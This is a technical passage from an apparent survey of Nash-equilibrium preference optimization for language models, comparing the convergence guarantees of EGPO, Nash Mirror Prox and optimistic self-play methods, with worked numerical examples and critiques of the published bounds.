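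The reliability argument is much weaker when the algorithm can query the true preferences instead of a learned approximation. Zhou and colleagues assume that it can, for example by asking human annotators. Their main theorem and simulations still concern the regularized game, and they add a result for the unregularized game with a small $\tau$. If the judge is right and the goal is a von Neumann winner, the bias is purely an approximation error, and reducing it is worth extra effort.

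The safety argument holds even with a perfect judge, since people may prefer answers that a developer has other reasons to avoid. Distance from the reference is then part of the objective, and the regularized equilibrium is the correct solution. But this justifies a particular value of $\tau$ only if that value reflects how much win rate the developer would give up to stay close to the reference. Munos and colleagues chose 0.008 from a sweep over four values between 0.005 and 0.02, which is a sensible way to tune a training method but gives no independent reason to treat the equilibrium at 0.008 as the goal rather than the one at 0.005.

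## Extragradient updates in the regularized game

When the KL penalty weight $\tau$ is small, mirror descent needs small steps to avoid overshooting too far, because the policy moves away from the point where the payoffs were measured. An extragradient update takes a trial step, measures the payoffs there, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the new payoffs. This lets the step size stay close to 2 however small $\tau$ is, so the number of steps grows like $1/\tau$ instead of $1/\tau^2$. Each step requires measuring the payoffs twice.

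### One step in the running example

Take the three-response game without a penalty, starting from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ with $\eta = 1$. The trial step is the plain self-play update computed earlier, which leads to $\pi_{t+1/2} = (0.178, 0.478, 0.343)$. The real step starts again from $\pi_t$ but uses the margins against the trial policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_{t+1/2})_y\big).$$

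| Response | Current policy | Trial policy | Margin against trial | Factor | Current × factor | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.200 | 0.178 | −0.0882 | 0.9156 | 0.1831 | 0.184 |
| b | 0.500 | 0.478 | −0.0661 | 0.9361 | 0.4680 | 0.470 |
| c | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.1378 | 1.1477 | 0.3443 | 0.346 |

The von Neumann winner breaks even against every policy in this game, so the divergence from it again changes by the logarithm of the normalizing constant. That constant is the sum of the sixth column, 0.99546, and its logarithm is −0.0045, so the divergence falls from 0.1220 to 0.1175. The plain step raised it by 0.0046. The duality gap falls to 0.266, compared with 0.276 after the plain step.

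The two changes are almost equal and opposite because the extragradient step reverses the sign of the normalizing constant's logarithm while barely changing its size. Let $V$ (0.0091 here) be the variance of the margins when responses come from the current policy. In a plain step, the margins average to zero and the logarithm is about $\eta^2V/2$. The trial policy gives more weight to responses with high margins, so it beats the current policy by a margin of about $\eta V$. By skew-symmetry, the current policy's responses have an average margin of about $-\eta V$ against the trial policy. The extragradient step uses these margins, which adds about $-\eta^2V$ to the logarithm and changes it to about $-\eta^2V/2$.

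Near the winner, an extragradient lap at $\eta = 1$ roughly halves the distance that a plain self-play lap almost doubles.

### From the implicit update to EGPO

What would the ideal prediction be? Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, start from an update that uses the payoffs against the *new* policy. With a reference policy included, it is

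$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_{t+1})_y\big).$$

This implicit update multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by at most $1-\eta\tau$ per step, for any step size up to $1/\tau$. At $\eta = 1/\tau$ the old policy drops out and the equation becomes the equilibrium condition, so a single step would solve the game. But $\pi_{t+1}$ appears on both sides, and solving for it is generally as hard as the original problem.

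Their predictive update replaces the unknown policy on the right with a guess from one mirror descent step. Each of the two players in their game makes such a guess. In a preference game the players are interchangeable, so Zhou and colleagues keep only one and obtain Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO):

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_t)_y\big),$$

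$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_{t+1/2})_y\big).$$

The first line is ordinary mirror descent with a reference penalty. The second repeats the step from the same starting point with newer payoffs. Only the payoffs need a prediction, because the formula accounts for the penalty exactly.

For exact updates, EGPO's Theorem 1 states that if $\eta \le 1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses, then from any starting policy with positive probabilities

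$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \;\le\; (1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0).$$

The theorem also bounds the divergence in the other direction, which the mirror descent theorems leave open, by $2/(\eta\tau)$ times the right-hand side. The trial policies converge at the same rate with slightly different constants. (The full theorem has further terms for noisy payoffs.)

### From KL divergence to the regularized gap

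With both divergences under control, Zhou and colleagues can bound the regularized duality gap. Their lemma says that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{gap}_\tau(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2n^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi) + 2\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\tau).$$

The proof expands an opponent's payoff around the equilibrium:

$$J_\tau(\pi',\pi) = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\tau) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi^*_\tau) + (\pi'-\pi^*_\tau)^\top A(\pi-\pi^*_\tau).$$

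The first term is what $\pi$ loses by deviating from equilibrium, and the second is what the opponent loses by deviating. The opponent can exploit $\pi$'s deviation only through the last term.

Every entry of $A$ is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so by Pinsker's inequality the last term is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi^*_\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi)}$. This is at most $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi^*_\tau) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi)/(4\tau)$. The terms involving $\pi'$ cancel, and doubling the rest gives the bound on the regularized gap stated earlier, whose first coefficient is $1/(2\tau)$ instead of $2n^2/\tau$. The factor $n^2$ is unnecessary. For 1,000 responses and $\tau = 0.1$, the coefficient is 5 instead of 20 million.

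Combining the lemma with the two divergence bounds, Zhou and colleagues conclude that

$$\mathrm{gap}_\tau(\pi_T) \;\le\; \left(\frac{2n^2}{\tau}+\frac4\eta\right)(1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0).$$

Because the right-hand side shrinks exponentially, an inflated coefficient adds only a logarithmic term to the number of steps. The limit on the step size affects that number much more.

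### The hidden dependence on the number of responses

EGPO's Theorem 2 covers the game without a penalty. With a uniform reference and the earlier choice of $\tau = \varepsilon/(4\log n)$, the final policy has a plain duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after $\tilde O(1/(\eta\varepsilon))$ exact steps, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The theorem does not assume a unique von Neumann winner.

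The theorem requires $\eta \le 1/(\tau+2n+1)$, so $1/\eta$ is at least $2n$ and the step count is $\tilde O(n/\varepsilon)$. Zhou and colleagues' comparison table lists this result as $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$, omitting the factor of $n$ even though it isn't logarithmic. With 1,000 responses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula in the proof gives about 14 million steps. For 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the largest allowed step size is below $10^{-1000}$.

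The algorithm doesn't need such small steps. To see this, let $M = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_t)$ be the length of the trial step and $N = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_{t+1/2})$ the correction after it. Zhou and colleagues' proof rests on an identity that, for exact updates, reads

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) ={}& (1-\eta\tau)\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)-M\big] - N - \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi^*_\tau)\\ &+ \eta\,(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_{t+1/2})^\top A(\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi_t).\end{aligned}$$

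Only the last term can push the policy away from equilibrium. They bound it using the largest sum over a row of the matrix, which can be as large as $n$. The inequality needs only the largest single entry, which is 1/2 for margins. The last term is then at most $\eta\sqrt{MN}$, and so at most $\eta(M+N)/2$. The negative terms in $M$ and $N$ cover this whenever

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{2}{1+2\tau},$$

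and the divergence still shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\tau$.

The identity also shows why the step size need not shrink with $\tau$. In mirror descent, the harmful term involves the distance to the equilibrium, and only a term proportional to $\tau$ offsets it. Here the harmful term involves two distances that the policy has just moved, and both appear in the identity with negative coefficients close to one. When $\tau = 0$, the same argument shows that the divergence from a von Neumann winner never rises for step sizes up to 2, but it gives no convergence rate.

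Cen and colleagues had already avoided the problem. Their theorem, for a uniform reference, requires

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau + 2\max_{y,y'}|A(y,y')|},$$

which is $1/(1+\tau)$ for margins. With win probabilities as payoffs, the largest entry is 1 and the limit drops to $1/(2+\tau)$. But adding one half to every payoff leaves the updates unchanged, so the larger limit applies in either case. Cen and colleagues accordingly get $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$ steps for the unregularized game with no hidden factor of $n$. EGPO's theorem adds bounds for the real policy $\pi_T$ where theirs bounds the gap only at the trial point, but it also introduces the dependence on $n$.

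With the larger step size, the calculation used earlier for mirror descent applies again. The divergence must fall from at most $\log n$ to $\varepsilon^2/8$, which takes about

$$T \;\approx\; \frac{2\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{8\log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps.

| Guarantee of a plain gap of at most ε, n = 1,000 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy, plain self-play | 1,400 | 140,000 |
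| Final policy, mirror descent with τ = ε/(4 log n) | 164,000 | 25 million |
| Final policy, EGPO's Theorem 2 as printed | 14 million | 164 million |
| Final policy, same update with η = 2/(1 + 2τ) | 1,200 | 18,000 |

The last row counts steps, and each step measures payoffs twice. Even so, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the final policy takes fewer payoff measurements than the average policy of plain self-play. For the 200-token responses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes about 660,000 steps, compared with 30 billion for mirror descent. That number of steps is still far beyond any practical training run, and the result requires a uniform reference, which for text produces almost nothing but gibberish.

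Cen and colleagues prove the same linear rate for an optimistic version that measures payoffs once per step and makes its prediction from the payoffs at the previous trial point. For $\tau \le 1/2$, its step size can be at most 1/2. The extragradient method measures payoffs twice per step but can take steps almost twice as long, so the two methods need a similar number of measurements. In simulations with 100 actions per player and random payoffs, they gave nearly identical curves.

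### Nash Mirror Prox

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, an earlier version of their proximal-point paper, reach a similar algorithm by a different route. Nash Mirror Prox defines each half of a step as an optimization problem. The trial policy minimizes

$$P(\pi_t \succ \pi) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{\tau}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t),$$

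where $P(\pi_t \succ \pi)$ is the current policy's win rate against $\pi$ and $\lambda$ is the method's own step size. The new policy minimizes the same expression with the trial policy as the opponent, while the last term still measures distance from $\pi_t$.

For $\tau \le 1/2$, $\lambda \le 2\tau$ and training that starts from the reference, they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\tau}\,(1+\lambda)^{-T}.$$

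At the largest allowed step size, each step divides the bound by $1+2\tau$, compared with $1+4\tau^2$ for mirror descent. The log-probability of every response also converges at a linear rate, up to a shared constant. None of these bounds depends on $n$.

Tiapkin and colleagues describe EGPO as working on the parameters of a softmax and their own method as working directly on policies. For exact updates with one parameter per response, this makes no difference. Solving the minimization problems gives exactly the two EGPO formulas, with

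$$\eta = \frac{\lambda}{\tau(1+\lambda)} .$$

Their largest step, $\lambda = 2\tau$, corresponds to $\eta = 2/(1+2\tau)$, the limit EGPO's proof gives with 1/2 in place of $n$. The better theoretical rate therefore comes from a better bound on the same algorithm.

The next table lists the number of steps, starting from the reference policy, needed to keep the plain duality gap from exceeding the equilibrium's by more than a target amount. The last three rows describe the same exact update.

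| Guarantee for the final policy | τ = 0.1, excess 0.1 | τ = 0.1, excess 0.01 | τ = 0.01, excess 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, Nan and colleagues | 177 | 294 | 23,000 |
| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues, n = 1,000 | 138,000 | 230,000 | 1.8 million |
| Predictive update, Cen and colleagues | 73 | 121 | 926 |
| Nash Mirror Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues | 38 | 64 | 466 |

Nash Mirror Prox takes two payoff measurements per step, which offsets much of its advantage over mirror descent at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 0.01$, it needs about 50 times fewer steps than mirror descent and about 25 times fewer measurements.

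For the unregularized game with a uniform reference, Tiapkin and colleagues also prove an $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$ guarantee for the trial policy. They recommend a reference that is uniform over only the responses in the support of some von Neumann winner. This would reduce $\log n$ considerably, but it requires knowing which responses those are.

The minimization problems have closed-form solutions for a table of probabilities but not for a neural network. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore analyze a version that solves each problem approximately by policy gradient. Even in the softmax model they analyze, their bound on the number of inner gradient steps is proportional to $1/c$, where

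$$c = \min_y \pi^*_\tau(y)\;e^{-34/(\tau\lambda)} .$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the exponent is −1,700, so the bound exceeds $10^{738}$ inner steps for each half of an outer step. The bound also depends on the number of responses again, because the least likely of $n$ responses has a probability of at most $1/n$. The result proves that the inner loop converges but gives no useful estimate of how long it takes.

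### EGPO as a gradient step

EGPO avoids the inner loop. Let $\theta_y$ be the parameter for response $y$, so that $\pi_\theta(y) \propto e^{\theta_y}$, and let $\mu$ be a fixed opponent. Zhou and colleagues use an online version of the IPO loss, which draws two responses $y$ and $y'$ uniformly and averages

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} - \frac{(A\mu)_y-(A\mu)_{y'}}{\tau}\right)^2 .$$

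Minimizing this loss completely would give the regularized best reply to $\mu$. EGPO takes only one gradient step. Apart from a constant that is the same for every response and cancels in the probabilities, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta;\mu) = \frac4n\left(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{A\mu}{\tau}\right).$$

A gradient step of size $\eta\tau n/4$ from $\theta_t$ therefore leads to

$$(1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta A\mu ,$$

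which is the logarithm of the EGPO update. Setting $\mu = \pi_t$ gives the trial policy. Setting $\mu = \pi_{t+1/2}$ and starting again from $\theta_t$ gives the new policy. The factor $n$ in the step size compensates for how rarely a uniform draw includes any particular response.

In EGPO the gradient step is the theoretical update, so there is no inner problem to solve. This is an advantage over methods such as INPO, whose theorem assumes that each round finds the exact minimizer of a loss. In practice people run a limited number of gradient steps per round, and the remaining error carries over into the next round, which the theorem doesn't account for. Ordinary mirror descent and Nash-MD can use the same loss as EGPO with different choices of $\mu$, and Zhou and colleagues implement both this way.

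The equivalence holds only if each response has its own parameter and the pairs are drawn uniformly. If the pairs come from the current policy, as in a common version of online IPO, the gradient for each response is weighted by that response's probability. The parameters of rare responses then barely change, and the step is no longer a mirror descent step. A neural network also breaks the equivalence, because changing its weights for one response changes the probabilities of others.

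### Where ordinary mirror descent does as well

Zhou and colleagues tested the exact updates on games with ten responses, drawing the win probability of each pair uniformly between 0 and 1. They used penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with step sizes of 0.0002, 0.02 and 0.1, and gave every algorithm in a comparison the same step size. EGPO's regularized gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected with linear convergence. They cut the curves off at $10^{-6}$, the limit of numerical precision.

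At $\tau = 0.1$, the step size was about twice the limit in EGPO's theorem, 0.047 for ten responses. The algorithm still converged, as expected if the limit depends on the number of responses $n$ only because of how the theorem is proved.

Nash-MD leveled off at a larger gap, which is consistent with it settling slightly away from $\pi^*_\tau$. Online IPO with pairs from the current policy did not converge linearly, and a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD converged only under a strong penalty. EGPO was among the fastest in every comparison, and its lead was largest at $\tau = 0.01$.

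Ordinary mirror descent performed about as well as EGPO under the stronger penalties. Zhou and colleagues consider this better than theory predicts, because they credit mirror descent with only an average-policy guarantee of order $1/T$. The theorem of Nan and colleagues now explains the result. It shows that mirror descent has the same per-step factor of $1-\eta\tau$ as EGPO for step sizes up to 0.004, 0.04 and 0.385 at the three penalties, and all three simulations used smaller step sizes. At these settings the two algorithms have the same guarantee, but mirror descent needs half as many payoff measurements.

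Comparing the methods at equal step sizes also hides the fact that extragradient tolerates larger steps. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, a linear approximation near the equilibrium suggests that mirror descent at its best step size removes 19% of the divergence per step, while extragradient with $\eta = 2/(1+2\tau)$ removes 40%. Extragradient takes two measurements per step, however, so both methods need nearly the same number of measurements for a given reduction. With $\tau = 0.01$, the figures per step are about 0.2% for mirror descent and 18% for extragradient.

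## Optimistic updates without regularization

The final-policy guarantees of the last three sections rely on a KL penalty, which biases the result. Optimistic updates need no penalty and instead use the last payoffs to predict the next ones. In plain self-play the policies spiral outward, but this prediction makes them spiral inward without extra payoff measurements. The average policy's duality gap then shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every preference game. With a small enough step size, the final policy converges to a von Neumann winner, in many games at a linear rate. That rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily slow.

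### Predicting the next payoffs

An optimistic step measures the payoffs once, whereas an extragradient step measures them twice. The optimistic step keeps two policies, a base policy $\hat\pi_t$ and a played policy $\pi_t$ whose responses go to the judge.

$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \hat\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_{t-1})_y\big), \qquad \hat\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \hat\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_t)_y\big).$$

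The first formula moves away from the base policy using last round's payoffs as a forecast. Once the actual payoffs are known, the second formula drops the forecast and moves the base policy with the real numbers. Eliminating the base policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(2A\pi_t - A\pi_{t-1})_y\big),$$

so the update counts the newest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones. This is optimistic multiplicative weights. In the running example with $\eta = 1$, the first four rounds are:

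| Round | Played policy | Gap of played policy | KL divergence of the base policy from the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.280 | 0.1220 |
| 2 | (0.158, 0.453, 0.390) | 0.268 | 0.1267 |
| 3 | (0.156, 0.396, 0.448) | 0.223 | 0.1224 |
| 4 | (0.160, 0.347, 0.493) | 0.181 | 0.1168 |

The divergence rises in the first round, because there are no earlier payoffs to predict from and the update is a plain self-play step. After that it falls. Under a linear approximation near the winner, the iterates circle the winner about once every 29 updates, and each lap halves their distance from it. An extragradient lap also halves the distance but needs twice as many measurements.

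### A faster bound for the average policy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied this update to language models in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, calling the method Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). The same group developed INPO, but here they drop the KL penalty from the game.

Their bound for the average policy comes from a standard regret inequality. Let $r_t = A\pi_t$ be the payoffs in round $t$, with $r_0 = 0$, and let $D$ be the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. Then

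$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\le\; \frac{D}{\eta} \;+\; \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_y\big|r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y)\big|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\|_1^2 .$$

The middle sum contains only the prediction errors, whereas for a learner that makes no prediction it contains the squared payoffs and can grow with every round. With perfect predictions, the sum would be zero and the regret would stay below $D/\eta$ regardless of the number of rounds.

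Self-play makes the predictions good. The opponent is the policy itself, so the payoffs change only when the policy does, and no margin changes by more than $\tfrac12\|\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\|_1$. For $\eta \le 1$ the negative sum therefore cancels every prediction error except the first round's, which adds at most $\eta/4$. With $\eta = 1$ the total regret is at most $D + \tfrac14$ however long training lasts. The gap of the average policy is $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, so

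$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{2D+\tfrac12}{T}, \qquad\text{with } D = \log n \text{ for a uniform start.}$$

Zhang and colleagues state a bound of $4\sqrt{D}/T$, using $\eta = \min(\tfrac12, \sqrt D)$, but their proof gives only about $4D/T$ when there are three or more responses. In that case $D$ exceeds 1, so the step size is 1/2 and the first term of the regret is $2D$ rather than $2\sqrt D$. The dependence on $T$ is the same, but the bound grows faster with the number of responses.

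| Guarantee for n = 1,000, uniform start | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy, plain self-play | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Average policy, optimistic self-play with η = 1 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Final policy, extragradient with a small penalty | 1,200 | 18,000 |

For 200-token responses and a duality gap of 0.1, the number of rounds falls from 460,000 to about 46,000. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the game, but it applies to the mixture of all the policies in the run, while ONPO as implemented returns the last one.

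### The two versions of ONPO

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Zhang and colleagues note that INPO's final policy converges because its objective includes KL terms. Their new game has no such terms, so they write that this convergence "may not hold". They say this about the plain update, and they are correct, because plain self-play moves away from a winner that gives every response positive probability. They give no final-policy theorem for the optimistic update.

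In the version published at NeurIPS, Zhang and colleagues add a last-iterate convergence guarantee. If the von Neumann winner $\pi^*$ is unique and $\eta \le 1/8$, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ is at most of order $C^{-t}$ for some constant $C > 1$. The algorithm is the same in both versions, but the uniqueness assumption is new. The proof relies entirely on the analysis in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

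The theorem gives no formula for $C$, so we can't calculate from it how many rounds are needed. The experiments were also far from the theorem's setting, with three or five rounds and a step size of 100, which is 800 times the limit. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, INPO's exact update also has a linear rate, though towards the regularized equilibrium, whereas Zhang and colleagues present the linear rate as something INPO lacks.

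### A linear rate without uniqueness

A unique von Neumann winner is a doubtful assumption for language models because a response can have equally good paraphrases. Chen and colleagues instead assume that some winner has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. This assumption allows infinitely many other winners.

Optimistic updates then converge to $\pi^*$, the winner closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. Every response ties with every winner in such a game, so an update changes the KL divergence from each winner by the same amount, the logarithm of the normalizing constant, and $\pi^*$ stays closest throughout. It is the winner with the highest entropy if the starting policy is uniform, and the winner with the smallest divergence from the fine-tuned model if training starts from one. The starting policy therefore affects the result even though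 no penalty term includes it.

The theorem uses three constants:

- $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in $\pi^*$ (Chen and colleagues write $\varepsilon$).
- $L$ is the largest entry of $A$ in absolute value, at most 1/2.
- $C_P$ is the smallest value, over all policies $\pi$ that are not winners, of $\max_y|(A\pi)_y|$ divided by $\|\pi-p(\pi)\|_1$, where $p(\pi)$ is the winner closest to $\pi$ in KL divergence.

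If $C_P$ is small, a policy can be far from every winner while all its margins are close to zero, so each update changes the policy only slightly.

For any step size with $\eta L < \tfrac12$ there is a burn-in time $T_0$ such that, for all $t \ge T_0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t) \;\le\; p_{\min}\exp\!\big(-c\,\eta^2\,p_{\min}^3\,C_P^2\,(t-T_0)\big), \qquad T_0 \text{ of order } \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_1)^3\,(\eta L)^2\,n^2}{C_P^4\;p_{\min}^6},$$

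where $c$ is a numerical constant. (These forms omit factors that matter only if $\eta L$ is close to 1/2 or $\eta$ is extremely small. Chen and colleagues also once write the update with a minimum, which would favor losing responses. Their implementation favors winning ones, as the formulas here do.) The inequality $\mathrm{gap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)}$ turns this into a linear rate for the duality gap of the unregularized game.

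In the running example, $p_{\min} = 3/11$ and $C_P = 0.275$. At $\eta = 1$, the expression $\eta^2 p_{\min}^3 C_P^2$ is 0.0015, while the linear approximation gives a true rate of about 0.046 per round. Chen and colleagues do not call either part of the bound tight.

The main improvement over Wei and colleagues is in how the bounds depend on these constants. As Chen and colleagues restate the older result for a uniform start, its rate contains the factor $n^{-3/p_{\min}}$, compared with $p_{\min}^3$ in their own result, and its burn-in time contains $n^{4/p_{\min}}$, compared with $n^2/p_{\min}^6$. With ten responses and $p_{\min} = 0.05$, the factor in the rate is $10^{-60}$ in the older bound and about $10^{-4}$ in the newer one.

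### The two phases of the proof

Chen and colleagues track the divergence from $\pi^*$ plus a small correction for the last prediction error:

$$\Theta_t = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t) + 4\eta^2L^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_t\|\pi_{t-1}).$$

Following Wei and colleagues, they show that each round reduces $\Theta_t$ by at least

$$(1-4\eta^2L^2)\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\hat\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)\big].$$

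So $\Theta_t$ never rises, and it falls quickly whenever the policy moves a lot.

During the burn-in phase, the policy can stall. Suppose nearly all the probability is on a few responses that are almost balanced among themselves, and the response that beats them has a probability of $10^{-30}$. Multiplying that probability by 1.2 barely changes the policy, so $\Theta_t$ barely falls. But the rare response's log-probability rises by a steady amount each round, and its probability becomes substantial after roughly $\log(1/\pi(y))/(\eta m)$ rounds, where $m$ is the margin by which it beats the others. In this example, that is about $69/(\eta m)$ rounds. Chen and colleagues add a second quantity, $\Phi_t$, to measure this progress. Once $\Theta_t$ is below $p_{\min}$, every response has a probability comparable to its final one, so this kind of stall can no longer happen and the linear phase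 begins.

Chen and colleagues' printed proof doesn't establish the polynomial burn-in time. In the main text, they combine $\Theta_t$ and $\Phi_t$ into one decreasing quantity. In the appendix, they define that quantity without $\Phi_t$, which makes it a rescaled $\Theta_t$ plus a constant, and then claim that it falls substantially even while the policy is stuck. That can't be right, because $\Theta_t$ hardly changes during that time. The argument in the main text may well be repairable.

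The linear rate itself has independent support from *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), which proves it for optimistic and extragradient updates in a larger class of games, including every two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium. The paper doesn't assume uniqueness, identifies the same limit, and proves a rate that applies from the first round. However, it doesn't give the rate in terms of simple constants such as $p_{\min}$, and its theorem requires a step size below 1/880.

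Polynomial dependence can be compatible with an earlier result by Lazarsfeld and colleagues that seems to contradict it. For games with a unique full-support equilibrium, they prove a linear rate that is exponentially small in $1/p_{\min}$ and show that this dependence is optimal. But a single rate that applies from the first round must be slow enough to hold while the policy is stuck, whereas a burn-in bound only has to include the time the policy spends stuck.

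### Tests on small games

Chen and colleagues built random games with $n = 10$ responses for tabular policies and $n = 100$ for a neural policy. They started from $m$ random policies with full support, then drew a random matrix against which all of them break even. When $m \ge 1$, the game therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption by construction. The neural policy was a three-layer network with a hidden width of 10 and random noise as its input, so the experiment tests neural parameterization rather than language. They say they lacked the resources to fine-tune a language model.

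In the tabular games, the optimistic update's duality gap fell linearly on every matrix, down to the plotting limit of $10^{-6}$. With the neural policy, it still did better than the other methods, though its gap was noisy. The regularized methods leveled off at a gap set by their penalty of $\tau = 0.001$. With a uniform reference, this bias is at most $2\tau\log n$, or 0.005 for ten responses and 0.009 for a hundred. The experiments confirm that optimism removes the bias, but only in games where the bias is small.

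SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge. ONPO's failure is the most informative because its exact update is optimistic multiplicative weights, which Chen and colleagues also ran separately. In that run, they used EGPO's method of one gradient step for each half of the update, which is exact for a tabular policy. For ONPO, they minimized a loss with at most 10 inner gradient steps, which they suspect was too few. The comparison is therefore evidence against short inner loops, but not against ONPO's theory.

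The step sizes also exceeded the theorem's limit. A grid search selected learning rates of 9 and 100, where 100 was the largest value in the grid. Dividing by $n/4$, the factor that relates the optimizer's learning rate to $\eta$, gives step sizes of 3.6 and 4, but the limit is 1 when $L = \tfrac12$. Convergence beyond the limit is plausible. In the running example, the theorem allows $\eta$ up to 1.25, but a linear approximation suggests that the winner attracts nearby policies for $\eta$ up to about 2.8.

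### One bad response breaks the assumption

Full support is close to impossible for text, though Chen and colleagues call it a natural assumption. Every response would have to tie with the winner, and a great many strings are gibberish. If we add to the running example a gibberish response $d$ that loses 90% of the time to each of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the winner is still $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ on the original three and gives $d$ zero probability. No winner then has full support, so $p_{\min}$ is zero and the theorem no longer applies.

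Full support is rare even without obviously bad responses. Suppose every margin is drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero. If $n$ is even, the matrix is invertible with probability one, so no policy can tie with every response, as a full-support winner must. If $n$ is odd, exactly one direction $v$ satisfies $Av = 0$, and a full-support winner exists only if all entries of $v$ have the same sign. By symmetry, all $2^n$ sign patterns are equally likely, and two qualify, so the probability is $2^{-(n-1)}$, which is one in four for three responses and one in 1,024 for eleven.

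Weaker results hold without full support. If the winner is unique, the theorem of Wei and colleagues still gives a linear rate, with the exponentially small constants described above. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), which first proved that the final policy of this update converges, also assumes uniqueness. If there are several winners and none has full support, Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proves that the final policy converges for a small enough constant step size, but does not give a rate.

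| Von Neumann winners | Final policy of the exact optimistic update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one uses every response | Linear rate | Chen and colleagues; Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
| Unique, leaves some responses out | Linear rate | Wei and colleagues |
| Several, all leave some responses out | Converges, no known general rate | Orabona |

Exact paraphrases are less of a problem than they look, although a language model that produces both paraphrases and gibberish seems to belong in the last row. If the judge treats two responses identically, both have the same margin in every round, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes and their combined probability follows the same update as a single response would. If we merge each group of exact paraphrases into one response and the merged game has a unique winner, the linear rate applies to the group totals. Near-paraphrases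 can't be merged this way because their win rates differ slightly. The winner may still be unique, but nearly equal win rates can make the linear rate extremely small.

### Arbitrarily slow convergence

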